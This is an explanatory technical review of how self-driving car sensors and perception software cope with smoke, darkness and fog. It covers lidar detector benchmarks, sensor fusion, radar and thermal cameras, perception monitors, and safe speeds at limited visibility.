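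The camera model failed only at the highest of five levels of simulated smoke, when its steering became too erratic for the car to set off. It also failed only at the highest level of simulated darkness. These levels don't correspond to measured visibility or brightness, so they can't be compared with a real smoke plume or with totality in a solar eclipse.

The lidar software failed at all three levels of simulated fog, and the researchers classed these failures as collisions. The software groups nearby points into objects using fixed rules and has no trained network, so the failures came from missing and false points, not from a lack of foggy training data. With random noise, another corruption, it kept over 94 per cent of its detections on recordings but still failed at every level on the road. During those drives, parked vehicles briefly disappeared from its detections and reappeared,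 which probably kept the planner from settling on a path.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the camera model with corrupted images and tested it in real conditions: low sun, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and a wet road. The original model completed one of 12 runs, and the retrained model completed all 12. Few of the corruptions closely resembled real conditions, so variety in the training images seems to matter more here than realism.

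This is encouraging for conditions that leave most of the information in the image. But both models trained on the street where they were tested, and 12 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. None of the runs involved real smoke.

Much larger models can also look robust on average. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model that plans a path and writes a short explanation for it. Over 1,996 driving scenes, its planned path was on average 2.00 metres from the one the car took. Darkening the images to 40 per cent of their brightness raised the average to 2.06 metres, and simulated fog with about 100 metres of visibility raised it to 2.09 metres.

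Individual plans changed more than these averages suggest. In the dark images, 52 per cent of the planned paths moved by more than 5 metres by the researchers' measure. That measure is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at all 64 points along the path, so 5 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point. The researchers describe 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes, which seems too strong.

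More worryingly, darkening the images changed 39 per cent of the model's explanations. In one scene, adding noise changed the explanation from "keep distance to the lead vehicle" to an instruction to continue because nothing needed attention. The model's expressed confidence was as high with corrupted images as with clean ones. Some of the changes were probably due to chance, since even very faint noise altered 18 per cent of the explanations. The darkening was also mild, at 1.3 stops compared with more than 14 during totality.

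Neither benchmark included both realistic smoke and a trained lidar detector. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports a third benchmark, in which simulated snow, rain and fog each roughly doubled the rate at which the paper's own model planned a collision. The model planned from recordings and did not control a car, so the test has the weakness that Lambertenghi and colleagues identified.

### Detectors in real smoke

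LiSmoke, the recordings that Zheng and colleagues made in canister smoke with a 64-beam lidar, fills part of this gap. They trained four common lidar detectors from scratch on clear scans from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving data. They then trained further copies on a mixture of those scans and scans with simulated smoke. The table gives the average precision for cars without and with simulated smoke in the training data.

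| Detector | Clear air (Waymo data) | Light smoke | Heavy smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 81.2 → 78.6 | 47.0 → 53.3 | 34.1 → 43.5 |
| PV-RCNN | 84.1 → 83.1 | 49.4 → 60.5 | 35.3 → 44.5 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 84.2 → 83.2 | 57.7 → 62.5 | 40.5 → 47.4 |
| PointPillars | 80.1 → 79.8 | 4.2 → 37.5 | 10.6 → 27.0 |

Every detector improved in smoke and got slightly worse in clear air. But the best heavy-smoke score, 47.4, is still far below every clear-air score.

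When trained on smoke, CenterPoint gains 9.5 points in heavy smoke but loses 2.6 in clear air, so its average over all driving would improve only if more than a fifth of that driving were in heavy smoke. A developer who cares only about the average might therefore not train on smoke. An operator could avoid the trade-off by using the smoke-trained detector only in smoke, if the car could reliably detect smoke.

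### How the smoke simulation works

The simulation starts with the movement of the smoke, which Zheng and colleagues compute in the game engine Unity. They divide space into a grid and track the smoke's concentration *ρ*, its temperature and the velocity *u* of the air. The concentration changes according to

∂*ρ*/∂*t* + *u* · ∇*ρ* = *D*∇²*ρ* − *γρ* + *S*

The terms on the left are the change in smoke over time at a fixed point and the smoke that the air carries past it. On the right, *D* sets how fast smoke spreads by itself, *γ* sets how fast it disappears, and *S* is the supply from the source. Similar equations govern the temperature and the air. Hot smoke rises, and an added force keeps small swirls from fading too quickly.

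Next, the program simulates a lidar scan. It treats each smoke particle as a tiny sphere and follows each laser beam until it hits one. It keeps only 17 per cent of these hits, chosen at random, because most real particles don't return enough light to register. It then adds a random error to each distance and corrects for the movement of the car during the scan.

The program then places the resulting point cloud next to a car in a real Waymo scan, for example against its side, rear or corner. It converts both sets of points into a range image, a grid with one cell for each direction of the laser. A smoke point can hide the part of the car behind it, leaving the kind of gap that real smoke causes. The car keeps its original label, so nobody has to label objects in a smoky scan by hand.

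The paper describes the simulation as physically accurate, but it simplifies the optics considerably. The steps it lists do not calculate how much a laser pulse weakens in the smoke, so the random choice of which hits to keep has to substitute for that calculation.

### Why fog simulation helps less

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with two others. The first, from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, alters a clear scan point by point. It weakens each object's echo, or replaces it with the fog's echo if that would be stronger. The second, from *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024), uses smoke from a generative network, which learns to produce new examples that resemble real ones. For that paper, several of the same researchers recorded real smoke around a vehicle with a 32-beam lidar to find ways to fool detectors.

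These are CenterPoint's scores after each kind of training:

| Added to the training data | Cars, light smoke | Cars, heavy smoke | Pedestrians, light smoke | Pedestrians, heavy smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.0 | 34.1 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Simulated fog | 51.0 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 31.9 |
| Smoke from a generative network | 52.0 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 34.9 |
| Smoke from the fluid simulation | 53.3 | 43.5 | 38.2 | 35.1 |

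The obvious explanation is that the simulated fog has the same density everywhere, so it fades distant objects smoothly. Smoke from a canister forms a plume that can hide half a car and leave the rest clear. Training on uniform fog gives a detector no examples of cars partly hidden in this way. Ikeda and colleagues criticise uniform models even for simulating fog, because real fog also drifts in patches.

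However, fog simulation doesn't help much more in fog than in smoke. In the original study, it raised five detectors' car-detection scores in real dense fog by 1 to 5 points. CenterPoint's gain of 3.8 points in heavy smoke is in the same range. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the method has a modest effect in both conditions and that smoke isn't especially hard for it.

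The position of the simulated smoke may matter more than its physics. Both smoke methods put a compact cloud right next to the object, where the researchers also placed the real canisters. For pedestrians, the generative network, which contains no fluid dynamics, did almost exactly as well as the full simulation. For cars in heavy smoke, it achieved about 70 per cent of the simulation's gain. When Zheng and colleagues moved the simulated smoke from the sides of cars to the front or rear, CenterPoint's heavy-smoke score rose from 43.5 to 50.7, an increase more than twice as large as the difference between the two smoke methods.

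A plume drifting across the road 20 metres ahead of a car would look different from a cloud that clings to one vehicle, and the gains might be smaller. Dreissig and colleagues observe that researchers often judge an augmentation (altered or simulated training data) realistic if it improves detection in real bad weather. LiSmoke shows that this test is weak, because a method can improve its score just by matching the experiment's layout.

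### How much of the drop is due to smoke?

CenterPoint's drop from 81.2 in clear air to 34.1 in heavy smoke doesn't isolate the effect of smoke. The clear-air score comes from data that Waymo's cars recorded with the company's own lidar on the streets where they drive. The smoke scores come from a different lidar at a different height, pointed at different vehicles. Detectors often do worse with an unfamiliar lidar even in perfect weather, because the spacing and brightness of the points change.

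Several results can't be due to smoke alone. PointPillars scored 4.2 for cars in light smoke and 10.6 in heavy smoke, although more smoke should make detection harder. With clear-air training, the other three detectors scored lower on pedestrians in light smoke than in heavy smoke. After training with simulated smoke, PV-RCNN scored 65.0 on pedestrians in light smoke, compared with 63.4 on Waymo's pedestrians in clear air. The LiSmoke pedestrians were presumably easier to detect for some other reason, such as being closer to the sensor.

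The study lacks a simple baseline score from running the detectors on the same vehicles, with the same lidar, before the canisters were lit. The difference between that score and the smoke score would be the effect of the smoke.

The gains from simulated smoke are more reliable, because they come from testing two versions of a detector on identical frames. Some of the benefit could still come from better tolerance of an unfamiliar lidar. PointPillars improved from 4.2 to 37.5 in light smoke, more than any detector improved in heavy smoke, which would make sense if the unfamiliar lidar had been hurting its performance as much as the smoke.

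Training also seems to be unstable. When Zheng and colleagues thinned the simulated smoke to 80 per cent of its points, CenterPoint's score in clear air fell from 78.6 to 58.3. Some other small changes to the smoke also produced clear-air scores near 58, but most produced scores of about 79, and they don't explain why. If an unlucky training run can lower a score by 20 points, differences of two or three points between methods don't mean much.

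It is also unclear how much further better training could raise the heavy-smoke scores. Nobody has yet reported training these detectors on part of the real LiSmoke recordings and testing them on the rest, which would show how far simulated smoke falls short of real smoke. Counting the lidar points left on each missed car would also help, because better training can teach a detector to find a car with 50 points on it, but not one with no points in the scan it uses.

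### Is there any training data for eclipses?

No public driving dataset appears to have been recorded during a solar eclipse. *ACDC* (2021), a widely used set of driving images taken in difficult conditions, covers fog, night, rain and snow. Companies may have private recordings from the eclipses of April 2024 or August 2026.

The closest public substitute for eclipse driving data is probably *ViViD++* (2022), which recorded the same routes repeatedly through the day and night to capture the changing height of the sun. Its dusk recordings match the light level of totality, but not the traffic, which mostly drives without lights during totality. Lidar doesn't need eclipse data. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark that corrupts both camera and lidar data, omits darkness from its lidar corruptions on the grounds that it has no effect.

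Developers could also make eclipse images by darkening daytime ones. Wang and colleagues criticise this as a way to imitate night, because it leaves out headlamps and street lighting. That omission is partly an advantage for eclipse images, since many of those lamps would be off. But software that darkens a clean picture has to estimate the noise the camera would produce in dim light.

A dark filter over the lens would make the camera produce real low-light noise. Under an overcast sky of 1,000 lux, a filter that passes one part in 200 would give the camera as much light as it gets in totality, with no sharp shadows. It would also dim traffic lights and brake lights 200-fold, whereas in an eclipse they stay at full strength. Recordings made this way could help train a detector to find pedestrians and unlit cars, but they would be misleading for anything that gives off light.

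## Would more kinds of sensor solve the problem?

A sensor that uses longer wavelengths than an ordinary camera may detect a pedestrian hidden by smoke. Radar passes through smoke almost unaffected, and thermal cameras can see through most of it. Neither can read a traffic light, so a car also needs ordinary cameras, along with software that gives them less weight when their view deteriorates.

### Why radar gets through smoke

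The 3.9-millimetre wavelength of a car's radar is 13,000 times the width of a 0.3-micrometre smoke particle. When a particle's diameter *d* is much smaller than the wavelength *λ*,

scattering ∝ *d*⁶ / *λ*⁴ and absorption ∝ *d*³ / *λ*

Smoke scatters almost no radar and absorbs only a little. In the dense plume with 50 metres of visibility, the extinction coefficient for green light is 0.078 per metre. If all of that came from absorption, which is a pessimistic assumption, the coefficient for radar would be about 0.00001 per metre, and 99.9 per cent of the signal would survive the round trip to an object 50 metres away. At most 3 per cent of a lidar signal would survive the same trip. The estimate is rough because particles don't absorb equally well at both wavelengths, but it could be wrong by a factor of 50 without changing the conclusion.

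*See Through Smoke* (2019) tested lidar and radar in a 12-metre corridor filled with three densities of machine-made smoke. Lidar gave very inaccurate maps even in the thinnest smoke, while a neural network trained in clear air turned the radar data into accurate maps at all three densities. However, a pedestrian is a much harder target for radar than the corridor's walls, which are large, flat reflectors.

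The long wavelength also makes radar images coarse. The smallest angle that a sensor can resolve, in radians, is roughly

*θ* ≈ *λ* / *D*

where *D* is the width of its antenna or lens. A resolution of one degree requires a radar antenna about 22 centimetres wide. Matching a lidar's 0.1 degrees would take 2.2 metres, which is wider than most cars, while the lidar needs an opening of less than a millimetre.

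Radar also misses anything that is only painted or lit. *R-fiducial* (Bansal, Dunna and colleagues, 2022) proposes special tags that would let radar identify stop signs in fog and fire exits in smoke. Tagging is sensible for a building, but a robotaxi would need tags on every sign in the city.

### Cameras that record heat

Objects at everyday temperatures give off infrared light, mostly at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. Long-wave infrared cameras, also called thermal cameras, detect wavelengths from 8 to 14 micrometres, so they don't need sunlight or headlamps.

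If extinction in smoke falls with wavelength as *λ*^(−*a*), with *a* between 1 and 1.6, a thermal camera keeps 81 to 96 per cent of its contrast at 50 metres in the dense plume, compared with 2 per cent for an ordinary camera. The exact figures are doubtful because they apply the formula to wavelengths far longer than those of visible light. The advantage should be much smaller in fog, because the droplets are about as wide as the wavelengths a thermal camera detects.

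In *FIReStereo*, Dhrafani, Liu and colleagues (2024) directly compared thermal cameras, an ordinary camera and lidar. They built a small-drone rig carrying two thermal cameras and a lidar, and recorded more than 200,000 thermal images, over half of them in smoke from training canisters or prescribed forest fires. Smoke severely degraded the output of the ordinary camera and the lidar, but the thermal image stayed clear.

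The researchers then trained networks to estimate distance from pairs of smoke-free thermal images and ran one in dense smoke. The results looked right, but the researchers could only judge them by eye, because the lidar that normally supplied the true distances didn't work in the smoke. The study is therefore good evidence that thermal light gets through smoke, but weaker evidence of how accurately a car could judge distance with it.

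Distance is a particular problem. Two cameras a distance *B* apart see an object shifted by *s* pixels between their images, which gives

distance = *f* × *B* / *s*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, about 408 here. With the cameras 24.6 centimetres apart, an obstacle at 7.4 metres, the median in the dataset, shifts by almost 14 pixels. At 50 metres the shift is only 2. The best networks had an average error of about 1.3 pixels without smoke, which means 0.7 metres at the shorter distance but makes the longer estimate almost worthless. Mounting the cameras 1.5 metres apart on a car would cut the error at 50 metres to about 5 metres. Another solution is to take the distance from radar. Peng and colleagues describe a method called RIDERS that does this in smoke, by fitting depth estimates from a thermal camera to radar points.

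Thermal cameras can miss things too. In *FIReStereo*, the smoke canister appeared as a bright spot with a trail of hot smoke, and the flames and hot gas at a real fire could hide much more of the scene. A pedestrian can also be hard to distinguish from a road surface close to skin temperature.

### Event cameras and gated cameras

Event cameras have the dynamic range to record even an eclipsed sun, so they could help with glare, tunnels and the bright horizon during totality. They help little in dense smoke, because their pixels typically respond only to brightness changes of about 10 per cent or more, and a dark coat behind thick smoke may differ from the road by only 1 per cent. Drifting smoke itself also triggers the pixels.

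A time-gated camera sends out a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light returns from a chosen distance. To record objects 40 to 60 metres away, it opens the shutter 267 nanoseconds after the flash and closes it at 400. Light scattered back by nearby smoke arrives before the shutter opens, so it doesn't wash out the picture. But the flash still has to cross the smoke twice, like lidar's pulse, so gating improves contrast without restoring the light lost along the way. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, mention SAMFusion, a design for bad weather that combines such a camera with other sensors.

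### How software combines sensors

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one description of the scene. Software can do this at three stages:

- **Raw data:** it merges the measurements themselves, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel. This preserves faint evidence but depends on precise alignment.
- **Features:** a network first converts each sensor's data into a grid of numbers that describe patterns, and a further network combines the grids. Most recent detectors work this way.
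- **Finished detections:** each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges their boxes. It can easily drop a failed sensor, but an object too faint for every detector is lost, even if the combined evidence would have been enough.

At any stage, the result depends on how much weight each sensor gets. For simple measurements with independent errors, the best combined estimate is

*x* = ∑(*x*ᵢ / *σ*ᵢ²) / ∑(1 / *σ*ᵢ²)

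where *x*ᵢ is one sensor's measurement and *σ*ᵢ its typical error. Suppose a camera puts a stopped car at 40 metres, with an error of 2 metres, and radar puts it at 44, with an error of 1. The camera gets 20 per cent of the weight, and the estimate is 43.2 metres. If smoke raises the camera's error to 10 metres, its weight should drop to 1 per cent. Software that still uses the clear-air error will leave it at 20 per cent, however bad the picture is.

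Park and colleagues measured the same problem in a detector that combines features. They sorted the K-Radar driving recordings by how much rain, snow or fog obscured the camera image. The table gives average precision for cars.

| Sensors | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Camera added, no reliability weighting | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
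| Camera added, weighted by reliability | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

Adding a camera improved detection in clear images but worsened it when weather blocked the camera's view. The drop was much larger with a second detector, whose score in fully obscured images fell from 38.8 to 25.4. Weighting brought the score back up to 38.4.

The software weights the camera's features pixel by pixel. During training, it learns how closely camera features match lidar and radar features in clear images, and how poorly they match in obscured ones. A small network then learns to predict this match, *R*, from the camera image alone. On the road, the software multiplies the camera's features by 0.2 + 0.8*R*, so a pixel with an *R* of 0 keeps only a fifth of its strength. When the researchers skipped this direct training and let the network learn its own weights, the overall score dropped from 78.6 to 76.4, so a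 badly trained weighting can be worse than none.

The method doesn't estimate how reliable the lidar and radar are, which Park and colleagues leave to future work. In smoke, that estimate is as necessary for the lidar as for the camera.

### A robot that switches to radar in smoke

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-LIVWO*, tested a complete system in real smoke and dust. Their robot drove through a coal mine with a camera, lidar, radar, motion sensors and wheel sensors. The task was odometry, which means working out how far and in which direction the robot has moved. The software handles smoke in four steps:

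1. It estimates *t*, the share of light that gets through the smoke, for sampled pixels in the image. In clear air, almost every small patch contains something nearly black in at least one colour, so brightness there is probably airlight. If the darkest value in a patch is 150 and the airlight is 200, *t* is about 1 − 150/200, or 25 per cent.
2. It averages these estimates into a visibility score. The score was 0.88 near the start of the route and 0.02 in the densest smoke.
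3. When the score falls to 0.4 or below, it reduces the camera's weight or ignores the camera, and adds speed measurements from the radar. A wall straight ahead approaches at the robot's own speed, and an object 60 degrees to one side at half that speed, so several readings together reveal the robot's motion.
4. When the score recovers, it brings the camera back.

A separate check detects long, smooth tunnels, where lidar scans look the same from one metre to the next. When it detects one, the software also uses the wheel sensors.

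| Version | Average position error |
|---|---|
| All sensors | 5.7 m |
| Without wheel sensors | 15.4 m |
| Without radar or wheel sensors | 24.0 m |
| Without radar | Failed in smoke |
| Separate radar-based system (4DRadarSLAM) | 45.5 m |

The radar-based system's poor result is a reason not to treat radar as a replacement for all other sensors. But some of the differences between systems may be due to chance. The version with neither radar nor wheel sensors finished the route, while the version with wheel sensors added failed, even though smoke doesn't affect them. Repeated runs would show how much the results vary.

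Using this method on a car would also take more than better hardware. An error of 5.7 metres is wider than a traffic lane, and odometry does not detect pedestrians. The robot moved at 0.3 metres per second, so it had 50 seconds to cover the last 15 metres before the densest smoke. A car at 50 km/h would have about one second. How promptly the software switched is also unclear, because Hu and colleagues report that it switched at 10 metres, but their plotted score there is 0.66, well above the threshold. The software could also mistake a white lorry filling the image for smoke, because the lorry has few dark pixels.

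### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's argument begins with cost and scale. According to Miller, the sensors and computers on a Waymo may have cost over $100,000 in 2019, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Cheaper cars sell in larger numbers, and more cars record more of the rare events a model can learn from. Roads are also designed for human sight. A car needs a camera to read signs, lane markings and traffic lights, but it doesn't need the other sensors if cameras can do the rest.

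Elon Musk adds that extra sensors can make a car less safe. Electrek (2025) reports his question: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Park and colleagues' results partly support him, since adding a sensor made their detectors worse in bad conditions. But that sensor was the camera, and weighting the sensors by reliability removed almost all of the harm. When sensors disagree, the car should rely on the one with the smaller expected error, which changes with the conditions.

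A better argument for using cameras alone in smoke is that the car can slow down. If its cameras can detect a stationary obstacle only from 15 metres away, it can still stop in time from 39 km/h, assuming it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. This works only if the car recognises how far it can see, an ability NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's cars.

The cost argument has become weaker. Miller reports that an early automotive lidar cost more than $75,000 in 2007, while some models cost about $500 by 2020. Waymo has cut the number of cameras on its newest design by more than half and is preparing to build tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Its cars now make driverless trips on a growing network of freeways, although Musk had also claimed that sensor conflict was why they couldn't drive on highways.

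### The case for several sensors

Supporters of mixed sensors argue that different sensors fail for different reasons, so one can work when another doesn't. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, showed videos in which lidar detected people about to enter the road before the cameras did. Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme, makes the same argument for radar in fog, glare and dust, according to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*. Both work for companies that use these sensors, and a few selected videos don't show how often lidar makes the difference.

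An admission from Musk is more persuasive because it goes against his own interest. In October 2026 he said that hard-to-see pets were limiting Tesla's robotaxi service at night (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Lidar doesn't need the animal to stand out against the road in visible light.

Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance to many carmakers, takes the idea furthest. Miller describes its robotaxi design as two systems running in parallel, one with cameras and the other with lidar and radar, each able to drive the car alone. If each system missed one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle for one in a million obstacles.

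### Do the sensors really fail independently?

Weather can cause several sensors to fail at once. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 in clear air. One obstacle in 10,000 is in dense smoke, where each sensor misses 90 per cent. The chance that both miss an obstacle is then

0.9999 × 0.001² + 0.0001 × 0.9² ≈ 0.000082

The rate at which both sensors miss an obstacle is about 70 times the product of their average miss rates. Almost 99 per cent of these joint misses happen in smoke, although smoke is very rare. Adding a radar that misses one obstacle in ten, with or without smoke, would cut joint misses by a factor of ten.

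An eclipse would not blind the camera as badly as smoke does, but even if it did, and were just as common, the lidar would still miss only one obstacle in 1,000. The eclipse would therefore add 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.001, or about one in 11 million, to the chance that both sensors miss an obstacle. The independence argument works well for an eclipse but badly for smoke, unless the car also has radar or thermal cameras. Even in an eclipse, no other sensor can replace the camera at a traffic light.

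*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) provides a rough test of both cases. Paek and Kong trained one detector on the K-Radar dataset to work with any combination of camera, lidar and radar, and it learned to give more weight to the most useful sensors. With all three, its average precision for cars was 79.3. Without the camera, as if an eclipse had made it useless, the figure was 77.3. With radar alone, as if smoke had blocked both camera and lidar, it was 47.3.

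These recordings contain no smoke. The detector used a single forward camera that scored only 14.8 by itself, so a good camera would contribute more than the test shows. The test also covers cars and larger vehicles, which reflect radar much better than pedestrians do, so radar alone would probably do worse on the people at a fire scene.

A car's sensors also depend on the same software to interpret their data. Zoox's robotaxi has cameras, lidar, radar and long-wave infrared cameras, according to The Robot Report, and FLIR confirmed that it would supply the infrared cameras (Clayton, *FLIR to Provide Thermal Imaging Cameras for Zoox Robotaxi*). A Zoox car still drove into heavy smoke in Las Vegas, and the company's remedy was new software. NHTSA's recall form doesn't include what each sensor recorded, but having sensors that work in smoke wasn't enough to keep the car out of it.

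Radar could still have helped once that car was inside the smoke. It can detect a stopped fire engine that the camera and lidar miss, but it would struggle to detect a hose on the road or a firefighter standing beside the engine. In dense smoke, radar is probably better used to help a car stop without hitting anything than to let it keep driving.

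## How does a car, or its operator, know when to stop driving?

A monitor is software that checks a car's perception during driving. It can test whether the sensor data are unlike the training data, or whether the car can see far enough to stop in time. These tests can give different results. In a deep partial eclipse, the light may be unfamiliar even though the road is clearly visible. If the training data included dense smoke, the sensor data may look familiar in such smoke even when the car can't see far enough to stop in time.

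### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

Most monitors for out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike anything in the training data, reduce each image to a single score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The simplest scores use the network's own output. For each class *c*, such as "car" or "pedestrian", the network produces a raw number *z*, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

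*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*_c) / ∑ exp(*z*_j)

The highest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. *MM++* (2026), a comparison of such scores, also gives the formula for the energy score:

energy score = *T* × log ∑ exp(*z*_c / *T*)

where *T* is a constant, usually 1. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 9, 6 and 5 in clear air, and 4, 1 and 0 in smoke. Softmax confidence is 94 per cent both times, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score drops from 9.1 to 4.1, so it registers that every class has become a weaker match. (Some papers, including *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), put a minus sign in front, so that a high energy means an unfamiliar input.)

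Other scores use the features, or patterns, that the network computes before it assigns a class. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, averaged each feature over the whole image to get one list of numbers per image. They stored the lists for all the training images and scored a new image by the distance from its list to the 50th nearest stored list. A related score, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If a feature averages 10 in training with a typical spread of 2, a value of 16 is suspicious because it is three spreads from the average, but it would be unremarkable if the spread were 10.

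In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared many scores on German street scenes with simulated fog and rain. The table gives the chance that a score ranks a random altered image as less familiar than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Score | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49% | 50% |
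| Distance to nearest training images | 57% | 42% |
| Highest logit | 63% | 62% |
| Spread of the softmax probabilities | 64% | 70% |
| Size of the network's gradients | 98% | 99% |
| Features from a large general-purpose image model | 100% | 100% |

The energy score did no better than chance, despite its theoretical advantage. The method in the last row combines a separate model, trained on a far broader range of images, with an estimate of how common each set of features is in the driving data. The choice of features seems to matter more than the formula, since Schmidt's version of the nearest-image distance used features from a different network and scored 85 per cent on simulated fog.

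Schmidt and colleagues also varied the fog. Their monitor scored 68 per cent when visibility was about 780 metres, 87 per cent at 390 metres and 98.5 per cent at 195 metres. The network it was monitoring lost little accuracy in the thinnest fog and much more in the thickest, so the monitor mostly missed fog that did little harm. A plume that cuts visibility to 50 metres should be even easier to detect.

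The monitor scored 99.9 per cent on the ACDC images of real bad weather, but this is less impressive than it looks, because it also scored 99.9 per cent on A2D2, an ordinary driving dataset included as a minor change of scene. The monitor detects unfamiliarity, as it was designed to, and reacts as strongly to a new camera or town as to a snowstorm. Its reaction is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the conditions are.

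Keser and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating clear-weather ACDC images as familiar too. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5 per cent of familiar images, one of their best monitors missed less than 10 per cent of the fog and night images but 35 per cent of the rainy ones. A monitor fitted only to daytime images would therefore probably flag totality, but one also fitted to night driving might not, and that might be the correct response.

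A monitor can also try to predict the detector's mistakes directly. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a lidar detector had missed an object within 50 metres in the corridor ahead of the car. It uses simple statistics from inside the detector, taken over four successive frames because failures often build up gradually.

The detector's own confidence scored 44 per cent at identifying frames with a missed object, which is worse than guessing. Such frames tend to be crowded, and in a crowded frame the detector is usually very confident about at least one object. The new monitor scored 70 per cent, but to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, it had to flag 76 per cent of the frames without one. About 15 per cent of all frames contained a miss, so only 18 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The test used ordinary recordings, and nobody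 has reported the same test in smoke.

### Measuring how far the car can see

Airport weather stations shine a light through the air, measure how much gets through or scatters, and calculate the extinction coefficient and the visibility from that, as *AIR-VIEW* (2025) explains. A car can do something similar with objects that it passes. According to the haze model, the difference between an object's brightness and the airlight shrinks by a factor of exp(−*βd*) over a distance *d*. If the camera records the same object at two known distances, then

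*β* = ln(difference when near / difference when far) / (change in distance)

Suppose the airlight is 200, and a dark signpost has a brightness of 180 at 60 metres and 150 at 30 metres. These values differ from the airlight by 20 and 50, so *β* = ln(2.5) / 30 = 0.031 per metre, and visibility is about 130 metres. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) describes a fuller version that solves for all the unknowns together using many tracked points. It works less well when the tracking software measures their distance poorly, which is likely in dense smoke.

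A network can also learn to estimate visibility from the whole image. *AIR-VIEW* cites a comparison of well-known networks in which the best put an image in the right visibility class only 52 per cent of the time. However, pilots need estimates of 10 miles or more, while a car only needs to tell tens of metres from hundreds. *FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated camera and lidar data for testing at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

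Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) describes combining data from sensors on the company's cars with readings from dedicated visibility instruments to produce a real-time visibility figure for each car. Waymo pools these figures into a map of fog moving through San Francisco, where conditions near the ocean can differ greatly from those at the airport weather station. The company doesn't say how accurate the figures are or mention smoke.

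Sometimes the obstruction is on the camera itself. *Helping Cameras See Clearly with AI* (Bajpayee) describes an early network for detecting this, NVIDIA's ClearSightNet. It marks regions of an image that are completely blocked, for example by mud or by sun so bright that the pixels contain no information, and regions where rain, glare or fog has reduced visibility but left something to see. It also outputs the percentage of the image in each category. The car can use these outputs to warn the driver, disable self-driving or give the camera's data less weight. The network takes about a millisecond per frame, so a car can run it on every camera.

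The software should use the location of the blocked part of the image as well as its size. Smoke over 5 per cent of the image is harmless if it covers only sky, but serious if it covers the lane ahead.

Published results for such networks can also be unreliable. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that WoodScape, a dataset of dirty camera images, has imprecise labels and data leakage. Data leakage is an overlap between training and test data that makes a network look better than it is.

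A car can also check its sensors against each other. Peng and colleagues describe a system that detects lidar failure by measuring how well the lidar's points overlap with the radar's. If radar registers a wall at 30 metres and lidar registers nothing beyond 5, something is probably blocking the laser. However, the researchers imitated smoke by deleting lidar scans, which is a much simpler failure than the false points that real smoke produces.

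### Most alarms will be false

Heavy smoke is so rare that even an accurate monitor will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm. To use invented numbers, if heavy smoke fills one minute of driving in a million, a monitor might detect it every time but also raise a false alarm in one clear minute in a thousand. A billion minutes of driving would then include 1,000 smoky minutes and about a million false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real.

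In general, if smoke fills a share *b* of the minutes, and the monitor raises an alarm in a share *h* of smoky minutes and *f* of clear ones,

share of alarms that are real = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With 1,000 cars on the road, this monitor would produce one false alarm a minute across the fleet. If each false alarm made a car stop in its lane, the monitor could easily cause more crashes than it prevented. Tesla faces the same trade-off with its poor-visibility warnings.

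Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than one might expect, because the cause of a false alarm, such as a smear on the lens, often lasts. A second sensor is more useful. If an independent radar check let through every real alarm and only one in a hundred false ones, about one in 11 of the alarms that passed would be real.

Knowing about a fire helps even more. If certain streets were smoky for one minute in a hundred on a given afternoon, 91 per cent of the original monitor's alarms there would be real. An operator could therefore set a lower threshold near a reported fire than elsewhere.

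The response can also depend on how likely the monitor's alarm is to be correct. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for a few seconds has almost no downside, so a weak alarm can justify it, but stopping in a traffic lane requires much stronger evidence.

### How fast can a car drive in smoke?

A car should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If it takes a time *τ* to react and then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it can stop within a distance *d* from any speed *v* that satisfies

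*vτ* + *v*² / 2*a* ≤ *d*

The table uses a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, slightly gentler than in the earlier examples.

| Distance the car can see | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h |
| 20 m | 43 km/h |
| 10 m | 28 km/h |
| 5 m | 18 km/h |

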